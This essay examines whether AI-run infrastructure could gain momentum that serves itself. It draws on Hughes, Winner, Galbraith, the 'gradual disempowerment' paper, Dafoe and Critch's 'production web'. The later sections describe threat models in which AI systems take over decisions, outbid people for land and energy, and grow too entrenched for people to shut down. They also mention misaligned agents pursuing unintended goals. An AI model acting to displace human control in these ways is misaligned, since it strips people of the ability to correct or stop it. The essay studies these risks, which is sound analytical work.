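# Can AI-run infrastructure acquire momentum that serves itself rather than people?

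## Large technical systems, momentum and what AI changes

A large technical system is a wide, capital-heavy network of equipment together with the firms, agencies, rules, experts and users that keep it working. Electricity grids, railways and telephone networks are examples. Historians have found that once these systems are large, they tend to keep growing in the same direction, and that their growth changes the markets, laws and habits around them. The American historian Thomas Hughes called this tendency technological momentum. The memorials in the Society for the History of Technology's *Thomas P. Hughes* credit him with much of the field's vocabulary. AI software may come to fill the jobs through which people have run these systems. The worry is that infrastructure could then grow in ways few people want, even if every AI system in it works as intended.

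The broad worry that AI-run infrastructure could acquire momentum that serves itself rather than people is hard to test. It is easier to test whether a system's growth can come to depend less on what people want from it, and whether people can still stop it.

Evidence on the first question would come from moments when demand changes. If households and firms wanted a tenth less electricity, would utilities build fewer power stations, and how soon? Evidence on the second would include who has the authority to halt expansion, what they would lose by halting it, and whether anyone has managed it before. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. A city's water supply closely follows what its users want and is almost impossible to switch off, while a prestige project that nobody uses may be cancelled in a single budget. Drift, the outcome to look for, occurs when a system's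 results move away from what the people it affects want and those people find the movement hard to reverse.

### What belongs to the system

Scholars have never agreed on a strict definition of large technical systems. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, instead list several attributes. These systems combine technical and social parts, cover large areas and cost billions or even trillions of dollars. Someone coordinates their parts towards a task, such as distributing water or power or collecting sewage, and their architecture varies with the task. Mature systems also resist change. The parts of an electricity system include coal mines, power plants, transformers, lenders, regulators, technical universities, engineers and customers. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, adds investment banks and public opinion.

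A technical system's environment is whatever influences the system but lies outside its control, and the boundary between the two moves. Hughes's main example, in his essay *Technological Momentum* (1994), is the Electric Bond and Share Company (EBASCO), a holding company that General Electric founded in 1905 and that came to control a number of American utilities through their shares. He was inclined to count a state regulator as part of the EBASCO system if EBASCO greatly influenced its members, and as part of the environment if it did not. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, quotes an earlier essay in which Hughes observed that systems tend over time to "incorporate the environment into the system", which removes sources of uncertainty. This makes it less certain that people can still stop a system, because an official who had the power to halt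 it early on may be part of it decades later.

Hughes called the people who assemble a system's technical, financial and political parts "system builders". Edison is the standard example. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1980s interview in American Heritage, Hughes said that Edison invented a whole lighting system, not just a bulb. Hughes's *American Genesis* (1989) describes the builders who rose around 1900, whose systems included mines, factories, banks and brokerage houses, along with large bureaucracies to run them. As a system ages, the leading role tends to pass from inventors to engineers, then to managers and financiers.

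### From invention to style

Hughes divided the life of a system into phases, which Sovacool and colleagues summarise as invention, transfer, growth, momentum and style. In the invention phase, somebody sees a use for a new product and finds the engineers and money to develop it. In the transfer phase, the technology moves to other places, where it usually needs adapting. During growth, the system adds capacity, territory and users, but unevenly. Some part always lags and holds back the rest, as when rising voltages on early transmission lines caused heavy power losses between the wires. Hughes called the lagging part a reverse salient, after a section of a military front that has fallen behind, and found that inventors concentrate on it until someone fixes it. The system gains momentum as past decisions begin to rule out later options.

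A technical system's style is the local character that law, geography and values give it. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single consolidated electricity supply, while greater London had 65 electrical utilities operating at ten different frequencies, largely because Parliament protected local government boundaries.

The order is loose. Hughes himself wrote that phases overlap and backtrack, according to the reading notes on his 1987 essay in Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, and his list there differs, with development, competition and consolidation among the stages. Sovacool and colleagues add later phases of reconfiguration, contestation and decline, so momentum is not where the story has to end. (They also use "drift" for something else, a contest over control of a mature system in which incumbents cling to the status quo.)

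### What momentum consists of

In *Networks of Power*, his 1983 history of electrification, Hughes borrowed from physics to describe a system as having mass, velocity and direction. In Shields's account, mass is the machines and structures, velocity is the rate of growth, and direction is the system's goals. Nobody has defined units for any of these, so the analogy can't be used to calculate anything. A system's momentum is explained by the things and people that make continuing cheaper or more attractive than changing course.

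Equipment is the first source of momentum. A power station lasts for decades and can do little except make electricity, so once it is built, running it usually costs less than replacing it. Trained staff are another source, because engineers' careers depend on the kind of plant they know. Hughes found that the electrical engineers of the 1920s, their professional bodies and the schools that trained them all had reasons of income and expertise to favour EBASCO's growth.

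Debt restricts later choices more tightly. EBASCO's managers recommended construction, its engineers carried it out, and the company sold stocks or bonds to pay for it. Bondholders then needed years of electricity sales to get their money back. Daniel Little, in *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), stresses the role of these investors and of suppliers, whose factories exist to make specialised machines for one industry. General Electric founded EBASCO, learned through it what equipment the utilities needed, and then supplied that equipment. Regulators also write their rules to fit the existing system, and textbooks pass professional habits on to people who never saw the alternatives.

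Everyone on this list can act for decent, ordinary reasons. Together they produced a company whose course Hughes thought only a very large historical event could deflect or break. He had the Great Depression in mind.

How widely the concept applies is less certain. Shields points out that Hughes seems to have worked it through a full historical narrative only twice, for electric power and for the German chemical industry, though his later essays add shorter examples. Hughes also changed the idea over time. In 1969 he described a firm under pressure from its own technology, almost as though it had no choice. By 1987 he was insisting that large systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum". Shields suggests drawing up a "momentum profile" for a system, which would describe how much momentum it has compared with similar systems and with its own past, which goals it is moving towards,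 and which outside forces are pressing on it. The profile would be a description rather than a measurement, but researchers could fill it in with evidence.

### Why age matters

Hughes placed momentum between two rival theories. Technological determinism holds that technical forces determine social change, as in the medievalist Lynn White's argument that the stirrup began the chain of events that led to feudalism. Social construction holds that social forces determine technical change. Pinch and Bijker, in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, used the bicycle to show that there was no single best design for engineers to find. Athletic young men saw the high-wheeled machine as fast and virile, and makers gave them larger front wheels. Women and older men saw it as a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars, and their objections led to lower wheels and saddles set further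 back. The air tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, which sporting cyclists did not regard as a problem, and they accepted it only when bicycles fitted with it started winning races.

Hughes thought both theories partly right, at different ages of a system. Few people depend on a young system, so changing it inconveniences hardly anyone. Land prices, state governments and the spread of alternating current all shaped the early utilities. By the 1920s EBASCO rivalled a large railway in capital, customers and influence on local, state and federal government, and the system shaped its surroundings more than they shaped it. Even so, Congress passed a law in 1935 restricting what such holding companies could own. "Technological momentum, like physical momentum, is not irresistible," Hughes concluded. In his view, people can shape a system most easily before it acquires political and economic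 attachments, and afterwards they have to press on several of its parts at once.

### Lock-in and increasing returns

Lock-in occurs when an earlier choice has become very hard to reverse, even if a better option exists. A common cause is what economists call increasing returns, where something becomes more useful to the next person who joins as more people use it.

Suppose newcomers rate design A at 10 points plus 1 for every thousand people already using it, and design B at 14 points plus the same bonus. If A has 5,000 users and B has none, the next newcomer picks A, by 15 to 14, which makes A slightly more attractive to whoever follows. If everyone had started with B, each of them would have been 4 points better off. Nobody is acting irrationally, and no single user can fix the outcome by switching. Little's examples are the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS videotape, which both outlasted their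 rivals, though survival alone does not show that the losing design was better.

In electricity, increasing returns have a physical basis as well. Engineers watch the load factor, the ratio of a plant's average output to its maximum over some period. A utility that sells only lighting might peak at 100 megawatts in the evening and average 25. If it signs up factories that run by day, the average can double to 50 while the peak stays the same, and the same plant earns twice as much. Reaching more varied customers requires a wider network, and the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Momentum*, gives this as a reason grids came to cover whole continents.

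Feenberg's example of a choice that cannot be reversed is the American car. Private motoring led to remote suburbs and the dismantling of public transport, and returning to buses and trolleys is now impractical because the dense cities they served well no longer exist. This complicates the test by demand, because a rise in use is weak evidence that a system gives people what they would have chosen. Demand for cars is strong in an American suburb, but the earlier growth of the road system created part of it. The political theorist Langdon Winner calls the general pattern reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the technical means available.

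Lock-in can keep a technology, such as a keyboard layout, unchanged for a century. Momentum is a related idea, but it describes growth and requires parties who gain from more building.

### Three different complaints

People who say that a technology has escaped control may mean any of three things.

People who say a system serves itself may mean that it has outgrown its purpose. The original need shrinks but the plant and expertise remain, so managers look for new uses for them, as a German chemical firm did with its costly wartime nitrogen works after 1918. Or they may mean that owners profit from the system's growth at other people's expense, in which case it still serves a purpose, but the purpose is the owners'. AI adds the possibility of a misaligned agent, a single AI system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

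A thought experiment helps to separate momentum from the owners' pursuit of profit and from faults in the AI model. If growth slows when the owners are replaced by others with no stake in expansion, profit was driving it. If the trouble stops when the model is replaced by one that follows its instructions perfectly, the model was at fault. If the system keeps expanding after both changes, because the debts, contracts, rules and surrounding habits still reward expansion, it has momentum of its own. Real cases will usually be mixtures, but the distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Retraining a model doesn't cancel a bond that falls due in twenty years, and a model with the wrong goals will still have them after the company is broken up.

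Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, similarly argues that the risk of an AI infrastructure is distinct from the risk of any AI system within it. He uses "structural misalignment" for cases where finance, infrastructure, technical capability, productivity and governance move at different speeds or under unequal conditions of power. The framework is conceptual, and Herrera does not test it on data. Because it includes unequal power, it also covers much of what belongs under the heading of owners' profit.

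Infrastructure without a mind can be said to serve itself through selection, to the extent that the resources it attracts and the rules it works under persist because they keep it going, whether or not they bring people what they want. Suppose a regulator lets a utility earn a fixed percentage on whatever capital it invests. Utilities that build more then earn more, and they can send more engineers and lawyers to the next hearing on the rules. A proposal to reduce consumption has no comparable backing. After enough hearings, most of the surviving rules favour building, though nobody set out to write them that way.

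Serving people and sustaining the system usually coincide, since customers pay for what they value and their payments keep the system running. They diverge when a system can get the money, permits and labour it needs without satisfying the people it affects.

### What AI might change

AI-run infrastructure means a large technical system in which AI makes most of the operating decisions and a growing share of the decisions about expansion. A network of data centres built for AI is not yet AI-run if people schedule its work, buy its power and choose its next site. A useful test from Herrera is that something has become infrastructure when others organise their work around it, access to it determines who can take part, and replacing it would cause serious disruption.

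People operated every system that Hughes studied. He thought that systems become more social and less technical as they mature, because a bureaucracy of managers and office staff usually takes a growing part in maintaining and expanding them. According to the Fandom notes, he also thought that people, besides inventing and designing systems, correct their errors by completing the feedback loop between a system's performance and its goal. A control-room operator who sees that the grid is failing a district can report it, and workers who object to what they are doing can strike. They also live among the people the system is supposed to serve. If software takes over these jobs, someone has to deliberately build in the error correction that came with the staff.

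Replacing people with software could also weaken momentum. Much of the inertia in Hughes's account came from careers and specialised knowledge, and software has no career at stake. An operator who wanted to run a grid on different principles might find it easier to change the software than to retrain a profession, although plant, debt and suppliers would stay as they were. So replacing people could make a system harder or easier to redirect, probably depending on whether those who can change the software have any reason to.

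There are four competing views of what happens next. The first, which Winner developed long before modern AI, is that large systems come to adjust human purposes to their own requirements, so that people end up wanting what the systems can supply. The second is that institutions have served people largely because they needed people's work, taxes and consent, and that AI removes this need. Proponents call the result gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without anyone seizing power. The third view, which opposes the first two, is that identifiable people, such as investors, executives and officials, drive the momentum and can stop it. The fourth is that AI that reliably follows instructions would keep systems on course, because people could tell it to correct any drift.

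## The view that large systems come to choose their own purposes

Momentum, in Hughes's sense, keeps a system growing in a direction that somebody once chose. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) made the stronger claim that large systems also shape the purposes people set for them. If so, it is hard to tell whether a system still serves anyone, because the system may have helped create the wants it satisfies.

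Winner disputes a view of technology that most people take for granted, in which someone has a purpose, picks a suitable tool, uses it, and judges the result against the purpose. That describes how people use a hammer, but almost nobody uses a power grid that way, because consumers deal with it only through the socket and engineers work only on their own part of it. Winner thought that with systems this large the sequence often runs backwards, and people fit their purposes to the system, which he called reverse adaptation.

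One of his smaller examples is American college admissions testing, where schooling began to change to suit the exam that was meant to measure it. The machine-scored exams could measure only what students could show by filling in squares with a pencil for four hours, and many final-year pupils spent much of their time practising for them. Teachers soon warned the testing organisation that schools would stop valuing writing unless the exam required it.

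### Ellul's expanding technique and Galbraith's planners

Winner drew heavily on two earlier writers, one of whom was the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. Ellul used "technique" to mean efficient methods of every kind, including administration and propaganda as well as machines. In *The Technological Society*, he argued that technique augments itself. He stated this as two laws, that technical progress within a given civilisation does not reverse and that it grows geometrically rather than by equal steps.

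Ellul's reason for the second law is that techniques combine. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of techniques more than quadruples the number of pairs, though most of them may be useless. Techniques also create problems that only further techniques can solve. His example is the kitchen waste-disposal unit, which made housework easier but sent food scraps into rivers. Bacteria need a lot of oxygen to break down the scraps, so people then had to find a way to add oxygen to the rivers.

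Ellul concluded that individuals hardly matter to this process, since anyone with the right training could make the next discovery. He pointed out that nuclear research had reached almost the same stage in five countries by 1939. But he attributed the United States' later lead to invasion, defeat and a lack of materials elsewhere, which are matters of war and wealth.

Winner objected that Ellul treated science and technique as one thing, described discovery as steady accumulation when historians find conflict and changes of direction, and ignored the gap between an invention in a laboratory and its use in the world. He restated the idea as a conditional claim that technique expands rapidly if people nearly everywhere want innovations, organised groups work at producing them, and there are existing methods to recombine. On this reading, the daily work of thousands of researchers and engineers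 is enough to explain the growth. Winner also kept Ellul's account of how purposes fade, in which people assume they already know what they want, stop arguing about it, and give all their attention to finding better means.

In *The New Industrial State*, the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1967) explained how large systems come to choose their own purposes by comparing the first Ford car with the Mustang of the 1960s. The makers of the first Ford could get ordinary steel from a warehouse in the morning and shape it that afternoon, and the machine shop that built the engine could have switched to steam power in a few hours. When customers complained that the brakes did not work, the makers promptly fixed them. The Mustang needed special steel, tools and engineers, and Ford had to commit itself to the design about eighteen months before the car appeared. A company in that position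 has to decide what to make before it can find out whether customers want it.

Galbraith called the response planning, meaning that a firm tries to settle in advance what it will pay, what it will charge and how much it will sell. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he was describing each corporation's largely uncoordinated efforts to secure stable surroundings, not a national blueprint. Textbooks have firms responding to consumers' preferences, but in what Galbraith called the revised sequence, the firm works out what it can make and then uses advertising and consumer credit to get people to buy it. He wrote that "the enemy of the market is not ideology but the engineer," blaming the technology for this rather than anyone's politics.

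### How purposes become a problem for planners

Winner combined these ideas into one argument. A steelworks needs ore, coal, electricity and railway wagons to arrive in the right order, and each of its suppliers depends on others. The more closely the parts depend on one another, the more damage a single failure does, so managers have to plan. Plans require predictable surroundings, and the easiest things to predict are those the planner controls. Managers therefore extend their control over their surroundings, as when an oil company buys wells because it doesn't trust the market in crude.

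The last step, and the controversial one, is to count the wishes of customers, voters and legislators as one more source of uncertainty for managers to reduce. People form these wishes independently of the organisation, and if they have the power to enforce them, they can upset its plans. Suppose a utility starts building a power station that will take eight years to finish. If the public decides in the fifth year that it would rather use less electricity, the utility is in as much trouble as if the turbines had failed to arrive. Even the organisation's founding purpose can get in the way if it limits how far the organisation may grow.

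This gives managers an incentive to influence what people want, but it doesn't show that they must. They can also cope with uncertainty by building in smaller units, holding reserves or keeping contracts short. Galbraith himself noted that very large firms can absorb their mistakes. General Dynamics lost $425 million on jet airliners and survived because it had annual revenues of around $2 billion from aircraft, submarines, missiles, telephones and much else. The argument is most convincing where plant takes years to build and has no other use, which is truer of electricity than of most industries.

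### Five patterns

Winner described five forms that reverse adaptation takes in large organisations. The first is control of markets, for which he used Galbraith's examples. A firm can buy its source of supply, or it can be so large that its trading partners have little choice. General Motors could put pressure on its parts makers by threatening to make the parts itself, while a Wisconsin dairy farmer paid whatever fertiliser cost. Two big firms can also fix prices and quantities by signing a long-term contract. Governments are the best customers, because for weapons and space projects the state would often guarantee a price that covered the costs and pay compensation if the technology failed.

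Large systems can also come to choose their own purposes through politics. Railways, oil companies, food and drug producers and utilities have all gained influence over the agencies that are supposed to regulate them. Winner complained that the US Food and Drug Administration regularly let food companies use untested additives, but he thought the best examples were public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which could more or less write its own instructions. Ellul expected the state to end up coordinating every large system, but Winner thought that organisations this powerful would resist such control and influence the state instead.

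In a third pattern, an organisation that has done its job looks for a new mission to match its capabilities. After landing men on the moon, NASA proposed a space shuttle, a new kind of short-take-off aircraft, missions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies in space. These projects had little in common, but Winner noticed that the basic argument for each was that the country should not break up such a capable team. Aircraft makers similarly needed new military contracts, and cities such as Seattle and Los Angeles depended on those companies.

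Organisations also spread the needs they serve, through advertising, promotion and the design of their products. Winner's deliberately trivial examples include the automatic garage-door opener and extra-dry deodorant. He thought these efforts kept people in a state of general neediness, ready to want whatever industry was best able to supply.

In the fifth pattern, an organisation finds or creates a crisis that justifies its expansion. If it holds most of the information about its field, it can do this without lying, by publishing selectively. Outsiders who can see a shortage seldom know enough to ask about its causes or the alternatives. According to Winner, when Congress lost interest in a new weapon, the US Defense Department could usually produce intelligence of a "gap" in exactly that area. If a rival power does the same, each side can cite the other's growth to justify its own.

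Some organisations combine the patterns. Winner found it particularly ironic that power companies in the 1970s spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis. He called such cases "double" reverse adaptations. The companies encouraged the demand, then cited the resulting shortage as a reason to build more. Such advertising is easy to find. In a 1961 issue of The Freeman, an advertisement from investor-owned electric companies told Americans to plan for "growth unlimited" and said the power would be waiting for them. But it ran long before the crisis, and it doesn't show how much of the later growth it caused. The shortage may also have been genuine, as Winner accepted.

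### People at the wheel

Winner often writes that "the system" needs or decides something, but he denied implying that machinery has a mind. By systems he meant "large sociotechnical aggregates with human beings fully present, acting, and thinking". The behaviour comes from the whole, roughly as a traffic jam comes from many drivers, none of whom wants one. He also denied that the patterns are universal. Sometimes an organisation does what people set it up to do, and sometimes the two kinds of behaviour mix. He predicted that reverse adaptation would matter more as large systems came to dominate more areas of life.

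The theory also doesn't require anyone to be fooled. Once a society depends on electricity, refusing to support the grid means bad service at best and social chaos at worst. A member of Congress who votes for a helpful tax rule or a new right of way is being realistic, and voters can follow the reasoning without technical training. Winner regarded this as part of normal politics. Each decision supplies something the system needs to continue, and enough of them may take a country far from its original purpose. This is the strongest part of his case, because it explains why people with no stake in a company would still vote for its expansion. It could apply equally to AI-run infrastructure if people had come to depend on it.

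### Would different people do the same?

If people are involved throughout, perhaps different people would act differently. Marxists objected that what looks like technical necessity is really the power of the ruling class. The British Marxist Ralph Miliband, writing about Galbraith's book, scorned the idea that a "logic of industrialization" was erasing the differences between economic systems. Winner replied that anyone in charge, whatever their class or interests, would have to take roughly the same steps to maintain the technology and keep it growing.

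Winner's main evidence is the Soviet Union, which replaced the owners of an entire economy. On the eve of the October Revolution, Lenin expected ordinary workers to take turns at administration, while engineers obeyed them as they had obeyed capitalists. He also wanted the most productive methods available, and in 1918 he recommended the Taylor system, an American method of analysing each movement in a job and eliminating the wasted ones. Winner argues that these aims conflicted, because such methods depend on hierarchy and a fine division of labour. He wrote in the 1970s that the regime had been a remarkable success in growth and military strength, but had failed miserably to abolish classes or give workers control. He used the same case to answer people who think that none of this matters as long as the economy keeps producing goods. The Soviet economy did produce them, he argued, but the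 revolution's aims were mostly forgotten.

The example gives Winner's view some support, but not much. Winner says it would be absurd to credit technology alone, since the leaders' personalities, factional fights, war and economic crisis all played a part. Lenin also recommended Taylor's methods because he admired them, so the case fits Winner's view about as well as it fits the view that leaders' choices matter. The new rulers wanted rapid industrial growth as much as the old owners had, so the case can't show what people with no stake in expansion would have done.

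### Self-interest, learned wants and a theory that fits everything

A simpler explanation of the five patterns is that managers like bigger budgets and shareholders like profits. Those motives are enough to explain why a company would buy out a supplier or lobby a regulator. Winner offered his theory as a supplement to this kind of explanation, arguing that people's motives change once they look to large systems to solve their problems. Residents of Seattle, for example, had little reason to care about orders for bombers until their city depended on an aircraft company. That is a fair reply, but on this account people still act out of self-interest, even if the system created it, and managers remain responsible for what they do. This matters because talk of autonomous technology can serve as an excuse. A page on the subject from Aberystwyth University quotes the computer scientist Joseph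 Weizenbaum, who complained in 1976 that even top managers were posing as innocent victims of technology.

Another objection concerns the fourth pattern. In an earlier book, Galbraith had argued that wants cannot be urgent if producers have to create them. Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* describes the economist Friedrich Hayek's reply that our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex. People learn all the others, including the love of music and literature, and a learned want can matter a great deal.

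Winner mostly avoids this objection because he never called manufactured needs false. Someone who wants a garage-door opener really does want it. He was concerned with whether the want arose independently of the supplier, since a want that the supplier created is a poor check on the supplier. He accepted that needs have always depended on the surrounding society, but said that deliberate manipulation of them had become much greater than in any earlier period. He gave no figures to support that comparison.

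Companies that try to manage demand may also fail. General Motors, Galbraith's favourite example, had about half of the American car market when he wrote, but its share had fallen by more than half by 2005, according to Econlib. His son James, also an economist, answered such critics in a 2007 foreword to Galbraith's book. He argued that Japan's carmakers belonged to a rival planning system, and that Washington responded by negotiating limits on their exports rather than relying on open competition. This shows that the American firms had political protection, but not that they controlled their customers, many of whom left anyway.

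Skidelsky (1996), in *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?*, lists other criticisms, including that Galbraith never explained how separate companies' plans added up to a planning system. Winner inherits this problem. If a gas company and an electricity company both advertise heating, each tries to shape demand, but their efforts partly cancel out and the customer still has a choice.

The most damaging objection is that almost any growth can be made to fit the theory. A supporter can say that advertising created any rise in demand, and that a company warning of a shortage is looking for an excuse to expand. If the shortage is real, the supporter can reply that the company still chose which facts to publicise. Regulators who help an industry can be counted as confirmation, and any who resist as among the exceptions that Winner allows. Winner suggested testing the theory by working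 out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending followed his model and how much followed the ordinary one. He didn't attempt this, and it would be hard, because the researcher would have to know what people would have wanted without the suppliers' influence.

Some of Winner's narrower claims could still turn out to be wrong. If utilities, or companies building data centres for AI, underestimated demand about as often as they overestimated it, it would be difficult to argue that they were exaggerating shortages in order to build. If organisations that had finished their work usually closed without looking for more, NASA would be unusual. The strongest evidence against him would be that new managers or governments regularly cut systems back while most of the plant and debt remained. He could not easily dismiss those cases as exceptions, because he held that whoever was in charge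 would be forced to do much the same.

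## The view that AI removes the dependence that kept systems serving people

The large systems Winner described had people at every level. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the economy, culture and the state have served people fairly well largely because none of them could run without human work and thought, and that AI could end this dependence.

Kulveit and colleagues later published a version of the paper as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI conference. The paper contains no experiments, so its conclusion depends entirely on its reasoning, which consists of six claims.

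### Why systems have served people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that large social systems are fairly well aligned with people, meaning only that the systems broadly produce what people want. They don't claim that the results are just, and they don't think this alignment is automatic.

Their second claim is that people maintain the fit in two ways. One is explicit control, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company and choosing what to buy. The other comes from the economy's need for people. Someone in a rich city can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas found the work worth their while, and because the customer has money, usually earned by doing useful work too. Nobody has to order the economy to supply coffee. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP and pay for labour about 60%, so most of the economy is people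 producing things for other people.

Governments depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a dictatorship needs most of its subjects to go along with it. If a government abuses the people it recruits its police from, the police may not defend it against a crowd. Ideas and customs need people to pass them on, so a custom that ruins its community tends to die out with it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this dependence has protected people poorly, since states and ideologies have driven people to murder and even genocide. But those systems still needed people, so people kept some influence, and systems that couldn't meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

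This dependence is easy to overlook because no one has seen a large society without it. The lack of a comparison also makes its effect hard to measure, so researchers have to rely on partial cases, such as oil states that need little tax from their citizens.

The third claim is that AI would weaken both kinds of influence. A strike has little force if the employer can run the plant without the strikers, and a boycott matters less as consumers' share of all spending falls. People could still vote, but the ministers they elected might rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain existing ones. A state that could fight and collect revenue without most of its citizens would also have less reason to educate them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. AI can increasingly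 work that out too, so people may have fewer jobs to move to.

Hughes explains why a large system is hard to redirect, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the people who redirect it. A grid with the same debts and power stations would still become harder to redirect if its experienced staff left and its regulators no longer understood how it worked.

The fourth claim is that AI could help companies act on incentives that are already bad for people. Media companies earn more when viewers can't stop watching, and they have used recommendation algorithms and A/B tests to make their products more addictive. Better AI could help them find addictive material much faster, and it would be doing what they asked.

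### Why people would give up control

People will lose influence this way only if they keep choosing to hand decisions over. Kulveit and colleagues name four economic pressures to do so, of which competition is the most important. If AI makes faster and better decisions about investments or suppliers, a company that has people check each decision will lose business to companies that don't.

The first companies to replace people with AI wouldn't feel they were losing anything. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a financial firm whose trading software beats human traders. The firm makes money and its rivals copy it. The loss might become clear only later, when a board overrules its AI's advice and the share price collapses because the advice was better. Officials might likewise find that they don't understand the systems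 running public services well enough to change them.

AI is also easier to scale up. Each new specialist takes years to train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI model for the cost of the computers it runs on. Investors can therefore expect faster growth from firms that rely on software. Gaps in regulation also gave employers a financial reason to choose AI over people. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and comply with safety rules, but AI had few equivalent costs when the paper appeared in January 2025.

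The fourth pressure, falling investment in human skills, can begin before the technology works, because the expectation that software will replace people can help bring about the replacement. Suppose a medical specialty takes ten years to learn and a hospital expects software to take it over in eight. The hospital trains fewer specialists, and students choose other fields. If the software turns out worse than expected, the hospital may have to buy it anyway because too few specialists are left.

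These pressures vary a lot between industries. A water company with a local monopoly could keep its human operators for decades without losing customers. For such infrastructure, the push to automate would have to come from elsewhere, such as owners who want lower costs or a government that fears falling behind a rival. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to feel military competition strongly. They also think rulers will like AI administrators, which work around the clock, take no bribes and never build a following of their own.

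### Why one system may not rescue another

According to the fifth claim, the links between systems can spread harm as easily as they can correct it. People might use one system to correct another by electing a government that taxes AI companies, for instance. But companies that profit from replacing people with AI can also influence legislators and public attitudes, as tobacco companies spent decades doing with their own profits. They will have more money to spend on this as AI replaces more people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI.

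Helping people who lose their jobs to AI can also weaken their influence over the government. Suppose most people have lost their jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a monthly income. This solves the immediate problem. But the government used to get its revenue from its citizens' work, which gave it some reason to listen to them. Now it gets nearly all of its revenue from a few companies, and citizens depend on it for their income. Citizens who object to a policy have little to withhold, and the government could threaten to stop their payments.

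Kulveit and colleagues find the same difficulty elsewhere. If the state protects people from manipulative AI-made media, it gains power over what they may read and say. If citizens instead get more direct power over the state, anyone who can manipulate public opinion gains power too.

This identifies a drawback of redistribution but doesn't show that a government would abuse its position. Much would depend on the form of the payment. Shares that citizens own outright would give a government less leverage than a benefit it can change in each year's budget, though the government would still control property law.

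### Richer but steering less

The sixth claim is that if these systems all drift away from people's wishes together, people will end up disempowered, meaning they can't command resources or influence outcomes to any real extent. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment.

In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while having less influence. They might live well on dividends or a universal income while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. Crime might fall and public services might improve even as voters have less and less say in how the government works. The paper compares the cultural effects to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and distribute it more widely, yet their cultures are marginal within the countries around them.

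In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even as the economy grew quickly. Companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that entertainment in virtual worlds could still be abundant, since computing might be cheap even when farmland was expensive. They think people could die out in the worst case.

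Relative disempowerment can occur without drift, because people may still be getting what they want, but it removes their means of correcting drift if it begins. It could be hard to notice, since the usual measures of success would look good while people still had the power to object. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity would no longer choose what to do with its resources. 80,000 Hours, however, notes that some versions might look like a utopia run by benevolent AI, and says it feels very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are.

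### Competition as a process of selection

The argument works only if competition is very strong, because otherwise a company or country that preferred human control could keep it. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2015 paper on technological determinism by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Dafoe argued that economic and military competition constrain large-scale outcomes, even though anyone can make uncompetitive choices for a while.

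Dafoe explained the mechanism in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Many groups may ignore a new technology at first, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. This can happen even if nobody wants the final result. Historians sceptical of determinism had said that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

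Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two centuries. By his account, they brought gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the skill. The sea made this policy safer than it would have been on the mainland. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived in steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan had a new government that was determined to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe also uses Hughes's case of Britain's many small electricity companies, which lasted until they became too expensive, partly because of war.

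This mechanism fills a gap in Winner's theory, because his Soviet example didn't show why anyone in charge of a large system would do much the same thing. If Dafoe is right, leaders who act differently tend to lose their position or their country's independence to those who don't. He also explains that historians disagree about this because those who study single inventions closely find people making choices, while those who study centuries find regular patterns. Both groups can be right. He compares them to scientists who study waves, some by watching ripples from wind or thrown stones, and others by travelling the coasts and noticing that the water rises and falls with the Moon.

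But Japan is an unusually clear case, as Dafoe says, and it also shows that a society can refuse a technology for about two hundred years. He accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although politicians still respond to warnings about losing ground to an adversary. The mechanism is therefore likely to be strongest for weapons and for industries that governments consider vital to security. It gives much less reason to expect that a town will be forced to automate its human-run bus service.

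### Automated companies that trade with one another

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applies a similar idea to companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He imagines software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another and with robot-run factories, until together they need nothing from any company outside the group. Critch calls this group a production web.

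The production web keeps selling people cheap goods, so competition lawyers, who judge harm by its effect on consumers, have no case against it. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or "merely appeasing" them. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

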